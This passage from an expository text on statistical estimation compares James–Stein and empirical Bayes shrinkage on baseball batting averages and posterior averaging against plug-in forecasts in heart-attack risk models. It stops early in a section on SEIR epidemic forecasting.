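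The equal numbers matter because the rule they used, which Willard James and Stein published in 1961, requires every measurement to be equally noisy. Efron and Morris also converted each average y to √45 · arcsin(2y − 1), a scale on which luck has a variance close to 1 for every player. On that scale, the James–Stein estimate is:

estimate = group mean + (1 − (k − 3)/V) × (player's value − group mean)

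Here k is the number of players and V is the sum of their squared distances from the group mean. If all 18 players had the same ability, luck alone would make V about 17. V was about 19, so most of the differences between the players were probably luck. The formula removes 15/19, or 79%, of each player's distance from the mean.

A frequentist can justify the James–Stein estimate without a prior. The raw averages have an expected total squared error of k = 18. Efron and Morris give an upper limit of k − (k − 3)²/(k − 3 + D) for the James–Stein estimate, where D is the sum of squared distances of the players' true abilities from their mean. If all the abilities are equal, D is 0 and the limit is 3. Taking the averages for the rest of the season as the true abilities gives a D of about 5.7 and a limit of about 7.1. The limit approaches 18 as D grows but never reaches it, so the James–Stein estimate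 has a lower expected error than the raw averages for every possible set of abilities.

A Bayesian can reach the same formula by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve with variance τ². The posterior mean then removes a fraction 1/(1 + τ²) of each player's distance from the centre. A full Bayesian would need a prior for τ², but Efron and Morris estimate the fraction from the 18 averages, since (k − 3)/V has an expected value of 1/(1 + τ²). Estimating the prior from the data in this way is called empirical Bayes. The estimate implied that the standard deviation of ability was about half that of luck over 45 at-bats, roughly 34 points against 66 (a point is .001).

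As with ridge regression, the forecasts are the same under either justification. The frequentist guarantee holds even if abilities do not follow a bell curve. The Bayesian derivation makes the formula easier to adapt, for example to players with different numbers of at-bats.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | James–Stein forecast | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
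| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Berry | .311 | .273 | .273 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

On the transformed scale, the raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56 and the James–Stein forecasts 5.01. The James–Stein forecast was closer for 15 of the 18 players. In ordinary batting averages, the root-mean-square error was 65 points for the raw averages and 35 for James–Stein. Forecasting the group average of .265 for everyone would have given 37, so James–Stein gained very little by keeping 21% of each player's difference from that average.

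### The Clemente problem

Stein's guarantee covers the total error, not the error for each player. Efron and Morris calculate that the expected squared error for one unusual player can be 4.6 times as high as with the raw average. The forecast for Clemente, the obvious candidate, was 56 points too low, but his raw average was almost as far off, at 54 points too high.

Efron and Morris also limited how far an estimate could move from the raw average. One limit gave Clemente a forecast of .334 and had a lower total error than plain James–Stein. A stricter limit gave him .351 but had a higher total error than plain James–Stein. They already knew from other seasons that Clemente was exceptional, and a Bayesian could have put that information in a prior for him alone.

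Pericchi and Pérez (2025), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, trace the excessive shrinkage of exceptional players to the combination of a bell-curve prior and squared error. Under those assumptions, every player's estimate moves the same fraction of the way to the mean. The paper uses priors with heavier tails, such as the Cauchy distribution, which make exceptional players less surprising. Estimates for extreme players then shrink much less, while those for average players shrink about as much as before. Giving the bell curve a larger variance would reduce the shrinkage for ordinary players as well.

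Pericchi and Pérez also show that the heavy-tailed prior isn't strictly necessary, because keeping the bell-curve prior but penalising errors on exceptional players more heavily gives exactly the same estimates as using the Cauchy prior with ordinary squared error. On the 18 players, the best heavy-tailed models reduced the prediction error by up to 7%. They also compared empirical Bayes and fully Bayesian versions and found that the choice between them mattered less than the shape of the prior.

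### Why a player with more at-bats shrinks less

Most players do not have the same number of at-bats. Brown (2008), in *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages*, uses a similar transformation, arcsin √((H + 1/4)/(N + 1/2)) for H hits in N at-bats. On this scale luck has a variance of about 1/(4N), whatever the player's ability. If abilities have variance τ², the fraction of a player's distance from the mean that the Bayesian estimate keeps is:

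fraction kept = τ² / (τ² + 1/(4N))

If the variance of ability, τ², is 0.0025, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 43 points for hitters near .250, then after 25 at-bats, when luck has a variance of 0.01, the forecast keeps 0.0025/0.0125, or 20%, of a player's deviation from the mean. It keeps half after 100 at-bats, when luck and ability have equal variance, and 80% after 400, when luck has a variance of 0.000625. If the mean is .250, a player who has hit .350 gets a forecast of about .270 after 25 at-bats and about .330 after 400.

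The result depends on τ² as much as on N. If τ² were 0.0005, the player with 25 at-bats would keep only 5% of his distance from the group mean, and the player with 400 would keep 44%. A method that underestimates how much players differ will therefore shrink every player's estimate too much.

*Contact, Power, and Balls in Play* (2026) splits the 2025 batting average into three rates: how often a hitter makes contact, how often he hits a home run, and how often his other balls in play become hits. Estimates of the first two rates differed from the observed rates by only 0.005 on average, while estimates of the third differed by 0.018 because luck affects it more. Aaron Judge hit .384 on balls in play, but his estimated ability was .308. Shrinking that rate on its own would have given .325. The estimate is lower because Judge hits many home runs, and in the fitted model such hitters tend to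 have lower ability on balls in play.

### Brown's test on the 2005 season

Brown used the first three months of the 2005 Major League season to forecast the remaining three. The estimates came from the 567 players with at least 11 at-bats in the first half. Brown scored the forecasts on the 499 of them who also had at least 11 in the second. Seven methods competed:

- The naive forecast repeats each player's first-half average.
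- The group mean gives every player the same forecast.
- James–Stein, in a version for unequal at-bats, moves every player the same fraction of the way towards a common mean.
- Two parametric empirical Bayes methods assume that abilities follow a bell curve and use the formula above. One estimates the curve's centre and variance by the method of moments, which matches the observed spread to the spread the model predicts. The other uses maximum likelihood.
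- Nonparametric empirical Bayes assumes no particular shape for the distribution of ability.
- The harmonic prior is fully Bayesian. It also assumes a bell curve but puts uniform priors on its centre and variance, then averages over the posterior.

The score is the total squared error on the transformed scale, minus the error that second-half luck would cause even if every player's true ability were known. Brown then divides by the naive method's result, so the naive forecast scores 1 and perfect knowledge of ability would score about 0. Neither step changes the ranking, because all the methods forecast the same players. Subtracting the error due to luck does make the gaps between methods look larger, since by Brown's figures luck accounts for about half of the naive forecast's expected raw squared error.

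| Method | All players | All players, weighted by at-bats | Non-pitchers | Pitchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group mean | 0.852 | 1.120 | 0.378 | 0.127 |
| Parametric empirical Bayes, moments | 0.593 | 0.626 | 0.387 | 0.129 |
| Parametric empirical Bayes, maximum likelihood | 0.902 | 0.607 | 0.398 | 0.117 |
| Nonparametric empirical Bayes | 0.508 | 0.560 | 0.372 | 0.212 |
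| Harmonic prior | 0.884 | 0.600 | 0.391 | 0.128 |
| James–Stein | 0.525 | 0.502 | 0.359 | 0.164 |

For all players together, the nonparametric method predicted best and James–Stein was a close second. The only fully Bayesian method, which used the harmonic prior, did worse than forecasting the same average for everyone. Poor performance was not specific to Bayesian methods, since maximum likelihood did just as badly, and Brown notes that its forecasts were numerically very similar to those of the harmonic prior. The method of moments did much better than maximum likelihood, although it assumes the same bell curve and differs only in how it estimates the centre and variance.

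### What went wrong with the bell curve

Brown gives two reasons for the poor results. The first is that batting ability does not follow a bell curve. Pitchers are chosen for their pitching, and most are poor hitters. They averaged .153 in the first half of the season, compared with .255 for everyone else, so the combined distribution looks more like two bell curves than one. This can't be the whole explanation, because it affects all the methods that assume a bell curve, including the method of moments.

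The other reason is that better hitters bat more often. Non-pitchers averaged 158 at-bats in the first half and pitchers averaged 25. Even among non-pitchers, those with higher batting averages tended to have more at-bats. The formula for the fraction kept assumes that a player's number of at-bats is unrelated to ability.

Maximum likelihood gives more weight to players with many at-bats because their averages are less noisy, which is sensible if at-bats and ability are unrelated. In 2005, however, the estimate of τ² came mostly from good hitters, whose averages are close together, so it was too small. The method then shrank nearly everyone almost completely to a centre that was itself too high, equivalent to a batting average of about .266. Pitchers hit .145 in the second half, so the plain group mean of about .240 was at least closer to their results. The method of moments gives all players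 roughly equal weight when estimating τ², so its estimate was larger and it shrank the averages less.

Brown also checked whether a player's ability stays constant through the season, which all the methods assume. A test comparing the two halves of the season, with the expected share of false alarms limited to 5%, flagged no players. The same test on ten-day periods flagged 32 of 419 players as streaky. Those streaks matter much more for forecasting next week's games than for forecasting half a season.

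### When the ranking changes

If this explanation is right, the harmonic prior and maximum likelihood should do better among pitchers alone, whose abilities roughly follow a bell curve and are almost unrelated to their at-bats. Both did, with maximum likelihood first at 0.117 and the harmonic prior at 0.128, about the same as the group mean. The nonparametric method, which had won overall, did worse than every method except the naive forecast. It needs many players to estimate the shape of the distribution, and there were only 81 pitchers.

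Among non-pitchers, all the methods except the naive forecast scored between 0.359 and 0.398. Brown writes that James–Stein did much worse than the others here, but it has the lowest (best) score in the table. The order may not mean much anyway. In simulations with the same numbers of at-bats, the gaps between these methods' scores had standard deviations of about 0.05 to 0.20, and Brown doubts that the order would be stable from one season to another. The simulations clearly confirmed only that the naive forecast is worse than all the others.

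Weighting each player's error by first-half at-bats also changes the order. James–Stein then has the lowest error, 0.502, and the harmonic prior overtakes the method of moments. Mistakes about pitchers now count for little, and the bell curve that the harmonic prior fits mostly describes regular players. The group mean falls behind the naive forecast, although a mean weighted by at-bats scores 0.741. As with the Brier and log scores, the choice depends on the use. The weighted error is more relevant to a manager who cares mainly about the regular hitters, and the unweighted error to one who wants a forecast for everyone on the roster.

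The amount of data matters too. With only the first month of data, the group mean scored 0.250, because a month's average is mostly luck and so the naive forecast was very poor. With five months of data, the group mean scored 0.955 among non-pitchers and James–Stein scored 0.808. Brown estimates that a player's own average would match the group mean as a forecast after about a season and a half of data for non-pitchers and more than three seasons for pitchers.

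The scores ranked the methods correctly for the 499 players and the error measure that Brown used, but they didn't show why the harmonic prior had failed, or that it would do well on pitchers. Someone who wanted to forecast only pitchers' averages and chose the method with the best overall score would have picked nearly the worst one. In principle a critic could have discovered this by scoring every subgroup separately, but there are many possible subgroups, and the scores for small ones are noisy. Brown knew which groups to separate because the methods' assumptions about ability and at-bats were plainly false for the full set of players.

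The third premise of the black-box argument therefore holds for new players drawn from the same mixture of pitchers and hitters, but not when the mixture changes. The assumptions that mattered here were about how players differ, and both Bayesian and frequentist methods can make them.

### Later attempts on the same data

Several later methods account directly for the link between ability and at-bats. *Group-Linear Empirical Bayes Estimates for a Heteroscedastic Normal Mean* (2015), which Brown wrote with Weinstein, Ma and Zhang, groups players with similar numbers of at-bats and applies a James–Stein rule within each group. Estimates for rarely used players, many of them pitchers, then shrink towards a low average, and estimates for regular players shrink towards a higher one. *Approximate nonparametric maximum likelihood inference for mixture models via convex optimization* uses a mixture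 model instead.

 That 2016 paper models each player's at-bats and hits together and lets the data determine how playing time and ability go together.

Sinha and Hart (2018), in *Estimating the Mean and Variance of a High-dimensional Normal Distribution*, kept a fully Bayesian approach but replaced the single bell curve with a mixture of several components. Each player's estimate shrinks towards the component he most probably belongs to. Xie, Kou and Brown (2012) used a frequentist method, which requires only that estimates for players with fewer at-bats shrink at least as much as estimates for those with more. It chooses the amounts of shrinkage that minimise the estimated error.

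| Method | All players | Non-pitchers | Pitchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic prior (Brown's result) | 0.884 | 0.391 | 0.128 |
| Xie, Kou and Brown | 0.408 | 0.261 | 0.091 |
| Bayesian mixture prior | 0.361 | 0.292 | 0.161 |
| Group-linear | 0.302 | 0.325 | 0.178 |
| Group-linear, groups chosen from the data | 0.288 | 0.349 | 0.168 |
| Joint model of at-bats and hits | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

With all players analysed together, the Bayesian mixture prior had less than half the error of the harmonic prior, so the failure in Brown's test came from the harmonic prior and not from Bayesian analysis in general. The frequentist method of Xie, Kou and Brown did best for pitchers and about as well as any other method for non-pitchers, but it shrinks everyone towards a single mean and fell behind when the two groups were combined.

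Some of these differences may be due to luck in how each player's hits fell between the two halves of the season. To check this, Weinstein and colleagues randomly shuffled each player's hits across the whole season 1,000 times and averaged the scores. Among non-pitchers, the group-linear method had scored worse than the method of Xie, Kou and Brown on the original data (0.325 against 0.261, where lower is better), but it scored better on the shuffled data (0.175 against 0.219). Shuffling evens out luck, but it also removes any real change in a player's ability between the halves, such as from an injury, which a real forecaster would have to deal with. The shuffled scores are therefore better evidence about the statistical method, while the original scores are closer to the actual task but come from a single season.

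Reusing the same season also risks tuning methods to the outcomes they are meant to predict. Martin (2012), in *Asymptotically optimal nonparametric empirical Bayes via predictive recursion*, reports a score of 0.096 for pitchers, better than that of any method in Brown's table. But Martin chose a tuning constant, separately for pitchers and non-pitchers, to minimise the prediction error on the second half of the season. Those outcomes were therefore no longer held out, and 0.096 is probably too favourable.

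Martin also compares the distributions of ability that the methods imply, and finds his own more realistic than Muralidharan's. Muralidharan's method had a lower prediction error for non-pitchers (0.314 against 0.353), but its distribution makes Ichiro Suzuki's career average of .324 an extreme outlier, although many players regularly hit above .300. Muralidharan's method is still better for forecasting non-pitchers' averages in the second half of 2005, where only the error matters. A realistic distribution is more useful for estimating how ability varies, or how often a hitter as good as Suzuki should appear.

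Data from other seasons give a cleaner test of Brown's explanation. *Nonparametric f-Modeling for Empirical Bayes Inference with Unequal and Unknown Variances* (2026) uses batting records from many half-seasons, split at random into one part for estimation and another for scoring. Methods that assumed a particular shape for the distribution of ability again shrank the estimates for players with low averages far too much. These methods had large squared errors for those players, and their 95% intervals had poor coverage.

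## Predicting deaths after a heart attack

Brown's baseball methods differed in several ways at once, so finding out why some of them failed took further tests. A cleaner comparison keeps the data, model and prior the same and changes only the last step, from a plug-in forecast to one averaged over the posterior. Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, made this comparison for models that predict whether a patient will die within 30 days of a heart attack.

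The data came from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving treatments with 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 (7.0%) died within 30 days. The model was a logistic regression, the most common model for yes-or-no outcomes in medicine. It multiplies each of a patient's characteristics by a coefficient, adds the results to get a score η, and converts the score into a risk of 1/(1 + e^(−η)). The score is the logarithm of the odds of death, so a score of 0 means a risk of 50%. The model used seven predictors: age, pulse, blood pressure, any previous heart attack, the severity of heart failure, and two for where in the heart the attack occurred.

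### One patient, two risks

The coefficients are uncertain, so each patient's score is uncertain too. Sadatsafavi and Riley approximate the posterior over the coefficients by a bell curve centred on their most probable values, which gives every patient a bell curve of possible scores. For a patient whose score has a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1, the plug-in risk is 1/(1 + e³), or 4.7%.

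The average risk is higher, because the curve that turns scores into risks gets steeper as the score rises towards 0. A score of −4 means a risk of 1.8%, and a score of −2 means 11.9%. Moving one unit up adds 7.2 percentage points, while moving one unit down removes only 2.9. The average of the two risks is 6.9%, and averaging over the whole bell curve also gives about 6.9%. A shortcut due to David MacKay gets close without any averaging. It divides the mean score μ by a factor that grows with the standard deviation σ:

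average risk ≈ 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m = μ / √(1 + πσ²/8)

(Here π is 3.14159…) For this patient m is −2.54 and the shortcut gives 7.3%. If a doctor gives a more aggressive treatment to anyone with a risk above 5%, this patient receives it under the averaged forecast but not under the plug-in one.

For patients with a positive score, averaging lowers the predicted risk instead. So under this approximation, averaging always moves the risk towards 50%, and moves it further when the score is more uncertain.

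### Which risk to act on

A treatment threshold implies a view about costs. A doctor who treats at risks above 5% and is undecided at exactly 5% is accepting 19 unnecessary treatments for each patient who needed one. At a threshold of 2% the exchange rate is 49 to 1, and at 10% it is 9 to 1. Vickers and Elkin built a score on this idea in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For a threshold z, the net benefit of a model is:

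net benefit = share of patients treated who would have died − share treated who would have survived × z/(1 − z)

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares net benefit to the profit of a trader whose income is in one currency and expenses in another. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding, for every 100 patients, 7 who need treatment and treating no one unnecessarily.

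Treating a patient whose true risk is p has an expected net benefit of p − (1 − p) × z/(1 − z), which simplifies to (p − z)/(1 − z). This is linear in p, so when p is uncertain, the average net benefit depends only on the average of p, and treatment is worthwhile when that average exceeds z. Among 1,000 patients like the one above, an average risk of 6.9% means about 69 deaths and 931 survivors. At a 5% threshold, treating the survivors unnecessarily does harm equivalent to 931/19, or 49, deaths, so treating everyone has a net benefit of about 20 deaths. With the plug-in risk of 4.7%, treating everyone would appear to cause a small net loss.

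By the same algebra, net benefit is a proper score, but not a strictly proper one, because forecasts of 6% and 60% get the same score at a 5% threshold.

As with the log score, the derivation shows only that the averaged risk is best for someone who accepts the model and the prior.

### Training on 250, 500 and 1,000 patients

With 40,830 patients the posterior is so narrow that averaging makes almost no difference. Sadatsafavi and Riley therefore drew training samples of 250, 500 and 1,000 patients, with about 17, 35 and 70 deaths respectively, and scored the forecasts on the patients they had left out. They repeated this 500 times for each size. Every run used four priors:

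- The flat prior treats all coefficient values as equally plausible, so its plug-in forecast is ordinary maximum likelihood.
- The Jeffreys prior is the many-parameter version of the one for the coin. Its plug-in forecast is identical to Firth's correction, a frequentist method.
- The log-F prior lets the analyst choose how strongly to shrink the coefficients.
- The ridge prior is a bell curve around zero whose width comes from the data.

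They added two benchmarks. One was frequentist ridge regression with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. The other was a fully Bayesian ridge model, fitted by drawing thousands of samples from the posterior instead of approximating it by a bell curve.

Their main measure was standardised net benefit, which is a forecaster's net benefit minus that of the better simple policy (treating everyone or treating no one), divided by the death rate. Treating everyone does well at a 2% threshold, so even a forecaster who knew who would die could score only about 0.27 there. The maximum is about 0.70 at 5% and 1 at 10%. The table gives the results for 250 training patients.

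| Method | 2%: plug-in | 2%: averaged | 5%: plug-in | 5%: averaged | 10%: plug-in | 10%: averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | −0.0186 | 0.0217 | 0.1919 | 0.2234 | 0.2912 | 0.2981 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.0137 | 0.0212 | 0.2157 | 0.2224 | 0.3047 | 0.3085 |
| Log-F prior | 0.0071 | 0.0236 | 0.2114 | 0.2327 | 0.3040 | 0.3215 |
| Ridge prior | 0.0087 | 0.0139 | 0.2015 | 0.2099 | 0.2896 | 0.3054 |
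| Frequentist ridge | 0.0081 | – | 0.1937 | – | 0.2832 | – |
| Fully Bayesian ridge | – | 0.0143 | – | 0.2125 | – | 0.2991 |

Averaging scored higher than plugging in for all four priors, at all three thresholds and all three sample sizes. Only one of the 36 differences was small enough to be simulation noise. At the 2% threshold, averaging raised the mean score over the four priors from 0.0027 to 0.0201 with 250 patients, from 0.0253 to 0.0303 with 500, and from 0.0357 to 0.0370 with 1,000.

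Sadatsafavi and Riley also estimated how many training patients the plug-in forecast would need to match the averaged one. At the 2% threshold, an averaged forecast trained on 250 patients did as well as a plug-in forecast trained on about 520 under the flat prior, and about 327 under the Jeffreys prior. With 1,000 patients, the equivalents were about 1,392 and 1,132. The improvement with 500 patients, from 0.0253 to 0.0303, is equivalent to sparing about 17 in every 1,000 patients an unnecessary treatment without missing anyone who needs it.

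Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2021), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, used 1,000 patients from the same trial to estimate how much doctors would gain from knowing the correct coefficients. At the 2% threshold, their fitted model improved net benefit by 0.0006 over the simple policies, and the correct model would have improved it by 0.0011. On that scale, which does not divide by the death rate, the gain from averaging at 1,000 patients is about 0.0001. That is roughly a fifth of the 0.0005 shortfall, though the comparison is only a rough guide because the figures come from separate studies.

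Vickers and colleagues argue that any improvement in net benefit, however small, justifies switching models unless the better model is more burdensome to use, for instance because it needs an invasive test. Averaging needs no extra information about the patient, and MacKay's shortcut performed almost as well as the exact calculation.

### Firth's correction

Sadatsafavi and Riley fitted each method to one sample of 500 patients, 27 of whom had died, and calculated the risk of death for an example patient, Sam, who is 61 and has a pulse of 100. Averaging over the posterior gave a risk 0.4 percentage points higher than the plug-in risk under each of the four priors. Switching from the flat prior to the ridge prior raised the plug-in risk by 1.2 points, from 3.2% to 4.4%, and frequentist ridge regression gave 5.0%. If the treatment threshold is 4%, whether Sam is treated depends more on the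 choice of prior or penalty than on averaging.

Sometimes the prior is essential. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, used logistic regression to estimate the strength of basketball teams from their results up to early December 2014. By then the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. Maximum likelihood puts their strength at minus infinity, just as it gives no chance of tails to a coin that landed heads on all three of its tosses. The software could not print infinity, so it reported a strength of −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97.

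David Firth proposed a remedy in 1993 to reduce the bias of maximum likelihood estimates in small samples. It adds a penalty, the logarithm of the Jeffreys prior, to the log-likelihood. The resulting estimate is the posterior mode under that prior, although Firth justified it by long-run bias, without appealing to beliefs. Kosmidis and Firth proved that the corrected estimates are always finite.

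The 76ers example also shows how averaging can fail. Treating the software's output as a bell curve with mean −19.24 and standard deviation 844.97 gives the 76ers a plug-in chance of beating the Spurs of about 4 in a billion, which is absurdly low. The averaged chance is 49%, which reflects almost none of the information in the data, even though the Spurs had won 13 of their 17 games. An averaged forecast is only as good as the distribution it averages over, and combining a flat prior with a bell-curve approximation can produce a terrible distribution.

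Something similar probably happened in the heart-attack data. In a sample of 250, about nine patients would have had an attack in one of the less common locations. If they died at the overall rate, then in about half the samples none of them would have died, which sends the coefficient for that location to minus infinity. This would help explain why, with a flat prior and small samples, the averaged forecasts had a larger mean squared error than the plug-in forecasts, even though the averaged forecasts had a higher net benefit. Sadatsafavi and Riley recommend a proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to one) unless the sample is very large.

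The results for Firth's correction also show that the Bayesian and frequentist labels are a poor guide to performance. With 250 training patients, its plug-in forecast scored higher than the fully Bayesian ridge model at the 5% threshold (0.2157 against 0.2125) and the 10% threshold (0.3047 against 0.2991), but slightly lower at 2%. With 500 and 1,000 patients, it scored higher at all three thresholds. The gaps are small, and Sadatsafavi and Riley calculated simulation error only for the comparisons between plugging in and averaging.

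One benchmark result does favour Bayesian methods. The fully Bayesian ridge model scored higher than frequentist ridge regression at every threshold and sample size. Both shrink the coefficients in the same way, but the frequentist version uses one penalty and one set of coefficients, while the Bayesian version averages over possible values of each.

### Too many expected deaths

Averaging improved one kind of calibration and worsened another. The calibration slope measures whether forecasts are spread out by the right amount. An analyst finds it by fitting a logistic regression to the held-out outcomes with the model's score as the only predictor. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low, which is typical of models fitted to few patients. Averaging made the forecasts less extreme, which brought the slope closer to 1.

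The other measure is the ratio of observed to expected deaths. A logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood always predicts the correct total number of deaths in its own training data. Most heart-attack patients have a risk far below 50%, so moving risks towards 50% raises them on balance, and the model then predicts too many deaths.

Firth's correction has this fault even without averaging. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues illustrate it in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (2021) with 100 people who lack a risk factor, 5 of whom have the event, and 5 people with the risk factor, 1 of whom does. Maximum likelihood gives risks of 5% and 20%. Firth's correction adds half an event and half a non-event to each group, just as the Jeffreys prior does for a coin, and gives 5.5/101 = 5.4% and 1.5/6 = 25%. The average predicted risk rises from 5.7% to 6.4%, which is 11.6% too high. Puhr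 and colleagues propose keeping Firth's coefficients but re-estimating the constant term β₀ so that the average risk matches the observed rate, which changes the risks to 4.9% and 22.8%. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) uses the same adjustment.

They also ran a simulation that seems to contradict the case for averaging. They generated data with ten predictors, between 500 and 3,000 people, and event rates from 1% to 10%. One competitor averaged Firth's risks over an approximate posterior, a method that Gary King and Langche Zeng had recommended for rare events. Puhr and colleagues show that this exactly doubles the error in the average risk. With 500 people, a 5% event rate and modest effects, Firth's correction overstated the event rate by 18% and the averaged version by 36%. The averaged version also had the largest errors for individual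 people in almost every setting:

| Method | Typical error in a person's risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Firth's correction, averaged | 4.8 |
| Firth's correction | 4.3 |
| Maximum likelihood | 4.0 |
| Firth's correction, constant re-estimated | 3.8 |
| Ridge regression | 2.8 |

The error here is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and true risks in the same setting. The posterior mean is guaranteed to minimise expected squared error if the true risks are drawn from the prior. The Jeffreys prior is symmetric around a risk of 50%, whereas the simulated events were rare. When Puhr and colleagues tried a single case with evenly balanced outcomes, averaging did better than a rival method that corrects in the opposite direction.

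The scores also differ. Puhr and colleagues measured errors over the whole range of risk, while an error affects net benefit only when it moves someone across the threshold. Predicting 1.5% for someone whose risk is 1% adds to the squared error but changes no decision at a threshold of 2%.

Sadatsafavi and Riley advise model developers not to fixate on the ratio of observed to expected deaths, because clinical utility matters more for decisions about individual patients. That is reasonable for a doctor choosing a treatment. But a hospital that uses the same model to plan intensive-care beds, or to judge whether its death rate is unusually high, needs an accurate total of expected deaths. For those purposes, the plug-in forecast or a re-estimated constant may be better.

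### Simulated patients

Real patients' true risks are unknown, so Sadatsafavi and Riley also generated artificial data. They varied the number of predictors in the true model and in the fitted one (5, 10 or 30), the share of patients with the outcome (5%, 15% or 30%) and the number of events per predictor (2.5, 5 or 10). They set the treatment threshold at the 25th, 50th or 75th percentile of the true risks, and ran 4,500 simulations.

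Averaging did less well here than on the GUSTO-I data. With 2.5 events per predictor and the Jeffreys prior, it helped as much as raising the number of events per predictor to 3.9 at the low threshold and to 2.9 at the middle one. At the low threshold, every method did worse than the best simple policy with 2.5 events per predictor, but better with 10. At the high threshold, averaging reduced the net benefit for all four priors at every sample size, for example from 0.0900 to 0.0810 with the Jeffreys prior and 2.5 events per predictor.

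A likely reason is that averaging raises risks below 50%. Near a low threshold, a model fitted to few patients gives some people risks that are too low, and averaging raises them to about the right level. Near a high threshold, the model's risks tend to be too high already, and averaging raises many of them further, so more people receive unnecessary treatment. The fully Bayesian ridge model had the highest net benefit at the high threshold for all three numbers of events per predictor, so a better posterior may avoid much of the problem.

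Sadatsafavi and Riley used the same simulations to check coverage, the share of 95% intervals that contained the patient's true risk.

| Method | 2.5 events per predictor | 5 events | 10 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 94.5% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| Jeffreys prior | 95.5% | 94.7% | 95.2% |
| Log-F prior | 95.4% | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| Ridge prior | 91.9% | 91.7% | 93.2% |
| Fully Bayesian ridge | 95.0% | 94.1% | 95.1% |

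Only the intervals from the approximate ridge prior were clearly too narrow. The flat-prior intervals, calculated from the maximum likelihood estimates and their covariance matrix, are the same as a frequentist's standard confidence intervals for the risk. They did about as well as the Bayesian ones. When the fitted model left out predictors that mattered, Sadatsafavi and Riley treated the best forecast such a model could make as the true risk, so coverage of patients' actual risks would be lower.

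### Averaging without a prior

One could describe the whole exercise as penalised frequentist regression. Sadatsafavi and Riley reply that this leaves out direct probability statements about a patient's risk, a natural way to use earlier studies as a prior, and the decision argument for the posterior mean. Direct probability statements may be easier to explain to a patient, but they don't change the forecast. A prior built from earlier studies would change it and could improve it a good deal, but none of the priors in their tests contained such information. The decision argument favours forecasting the average, but a forecaster needs only some distribution of plausible risks to use it.

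A frequentist can produce such a distribution by bootstrapping, which means refitting the model to many alternative training sets, each made by drawing patients from the original training data at random, with replacement. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give the example of a man who would have a biopsy for prostate cancer if his risk were at least 5%. The ordinary plug-in risk was 5.1%, and the average over the bootstrapped models was 4.7%, so averaging changed the decision to no biopsy. The average was below the plug-in risk, unlike in the example with a score of −3, because the bootstrapped risks were not centred on the plug-in risk and had a median of 4.3%.

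Theory also gives a reason to average that does not depend on believing a prior. In *Logistic Regression* (2018), Foster, Kale and colleagues considered forecasts made one at a time, where an opponent may choose the results, and measured regret against the best single set of coefficients. Earlier researchers had shown that if large coefficients are allowed, an opponent can force any plug-in rule into a regret that grows like the square root of the number of forecasts, n. Foster and colleagues proved that averaging over the coefficients limits the growth to roughly the logarithm of n. For 10,000 forecasts, the square root is 100 and the logarithm about 9, though both bounds also involve other factors. A plug-in rule must choose a single logistic curve each time. An average of several logistic curves is usually not a logistic curve, so averaging allows forecasts that the plug-in rule cannot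 make. Foster and colleagues note that their method is a form of Bayesian averaging, but their guarantee holds for any series of results.

*An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2019) avoids the same limitation without a posterior. For each new patient, its rule fits the logistic regression twice, once with the patient added to the training data as a death and once as a survivor. It takes the probability of death from the first fit and the probability of survival from the second, then rescales the two to add up to one. The same method can be applied to a coin that has landed heads in all three of its tosses. Adding a fourth head gives heads a probability of 4/4, and adding a tail instead gives tails a probability of 1/4. Rescaling gives heads a probability of 1/(1 + 1/4), or 0.8, the same forecast as Laplace's rule of succession.

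## Forecasting epidemics

In the heart-attack study, the patients used for training and scoring came from the same trial. Epidemic forecasters rarely have that advantage. While cases are still rising, the data contain no example of a fall, so any forecast of the turning point depends mostly on the model.

Karami, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting*, fitted the same models to the same outbreaks with a frequentist method and a Bayesian one. The frequentist method was least squares, which picks the parameters whose curve has the smallest sum of squared differences from the reported counts. To measure uncertainty, they used a parametric bootstrap, adding random normal noise to the fitted curve to create many artificial datasets, refitting the model to each one, and forecasting from each refit. The Bayesian method assumed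 the same normal noise and used the program Stan to draw thousands of parameter sets from the posterior and make a forecast from each. They ran it once with uniform priors and once with normal priors.

### The SEIR model

Most of the fits used the SEIR model, which divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the exposed (E), who are infected but can't yet infect others, the infectious (I) and the recovered (R). The model describes how each group changes per day:

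dS/dt = −βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE

dI/dt = κE − γI

dR/dt = γI

While nearly everyone is susceptible, an infectious person infects β others per day and stays infectious for 1/γ days on average. The basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects at the start of an outbreak, is therefore β/γ. Each of the E exposed people becomes infectious at rate κ. Health authorities learn of only a share ρ of infections, so the expected number of reported cases per day is ρκE.

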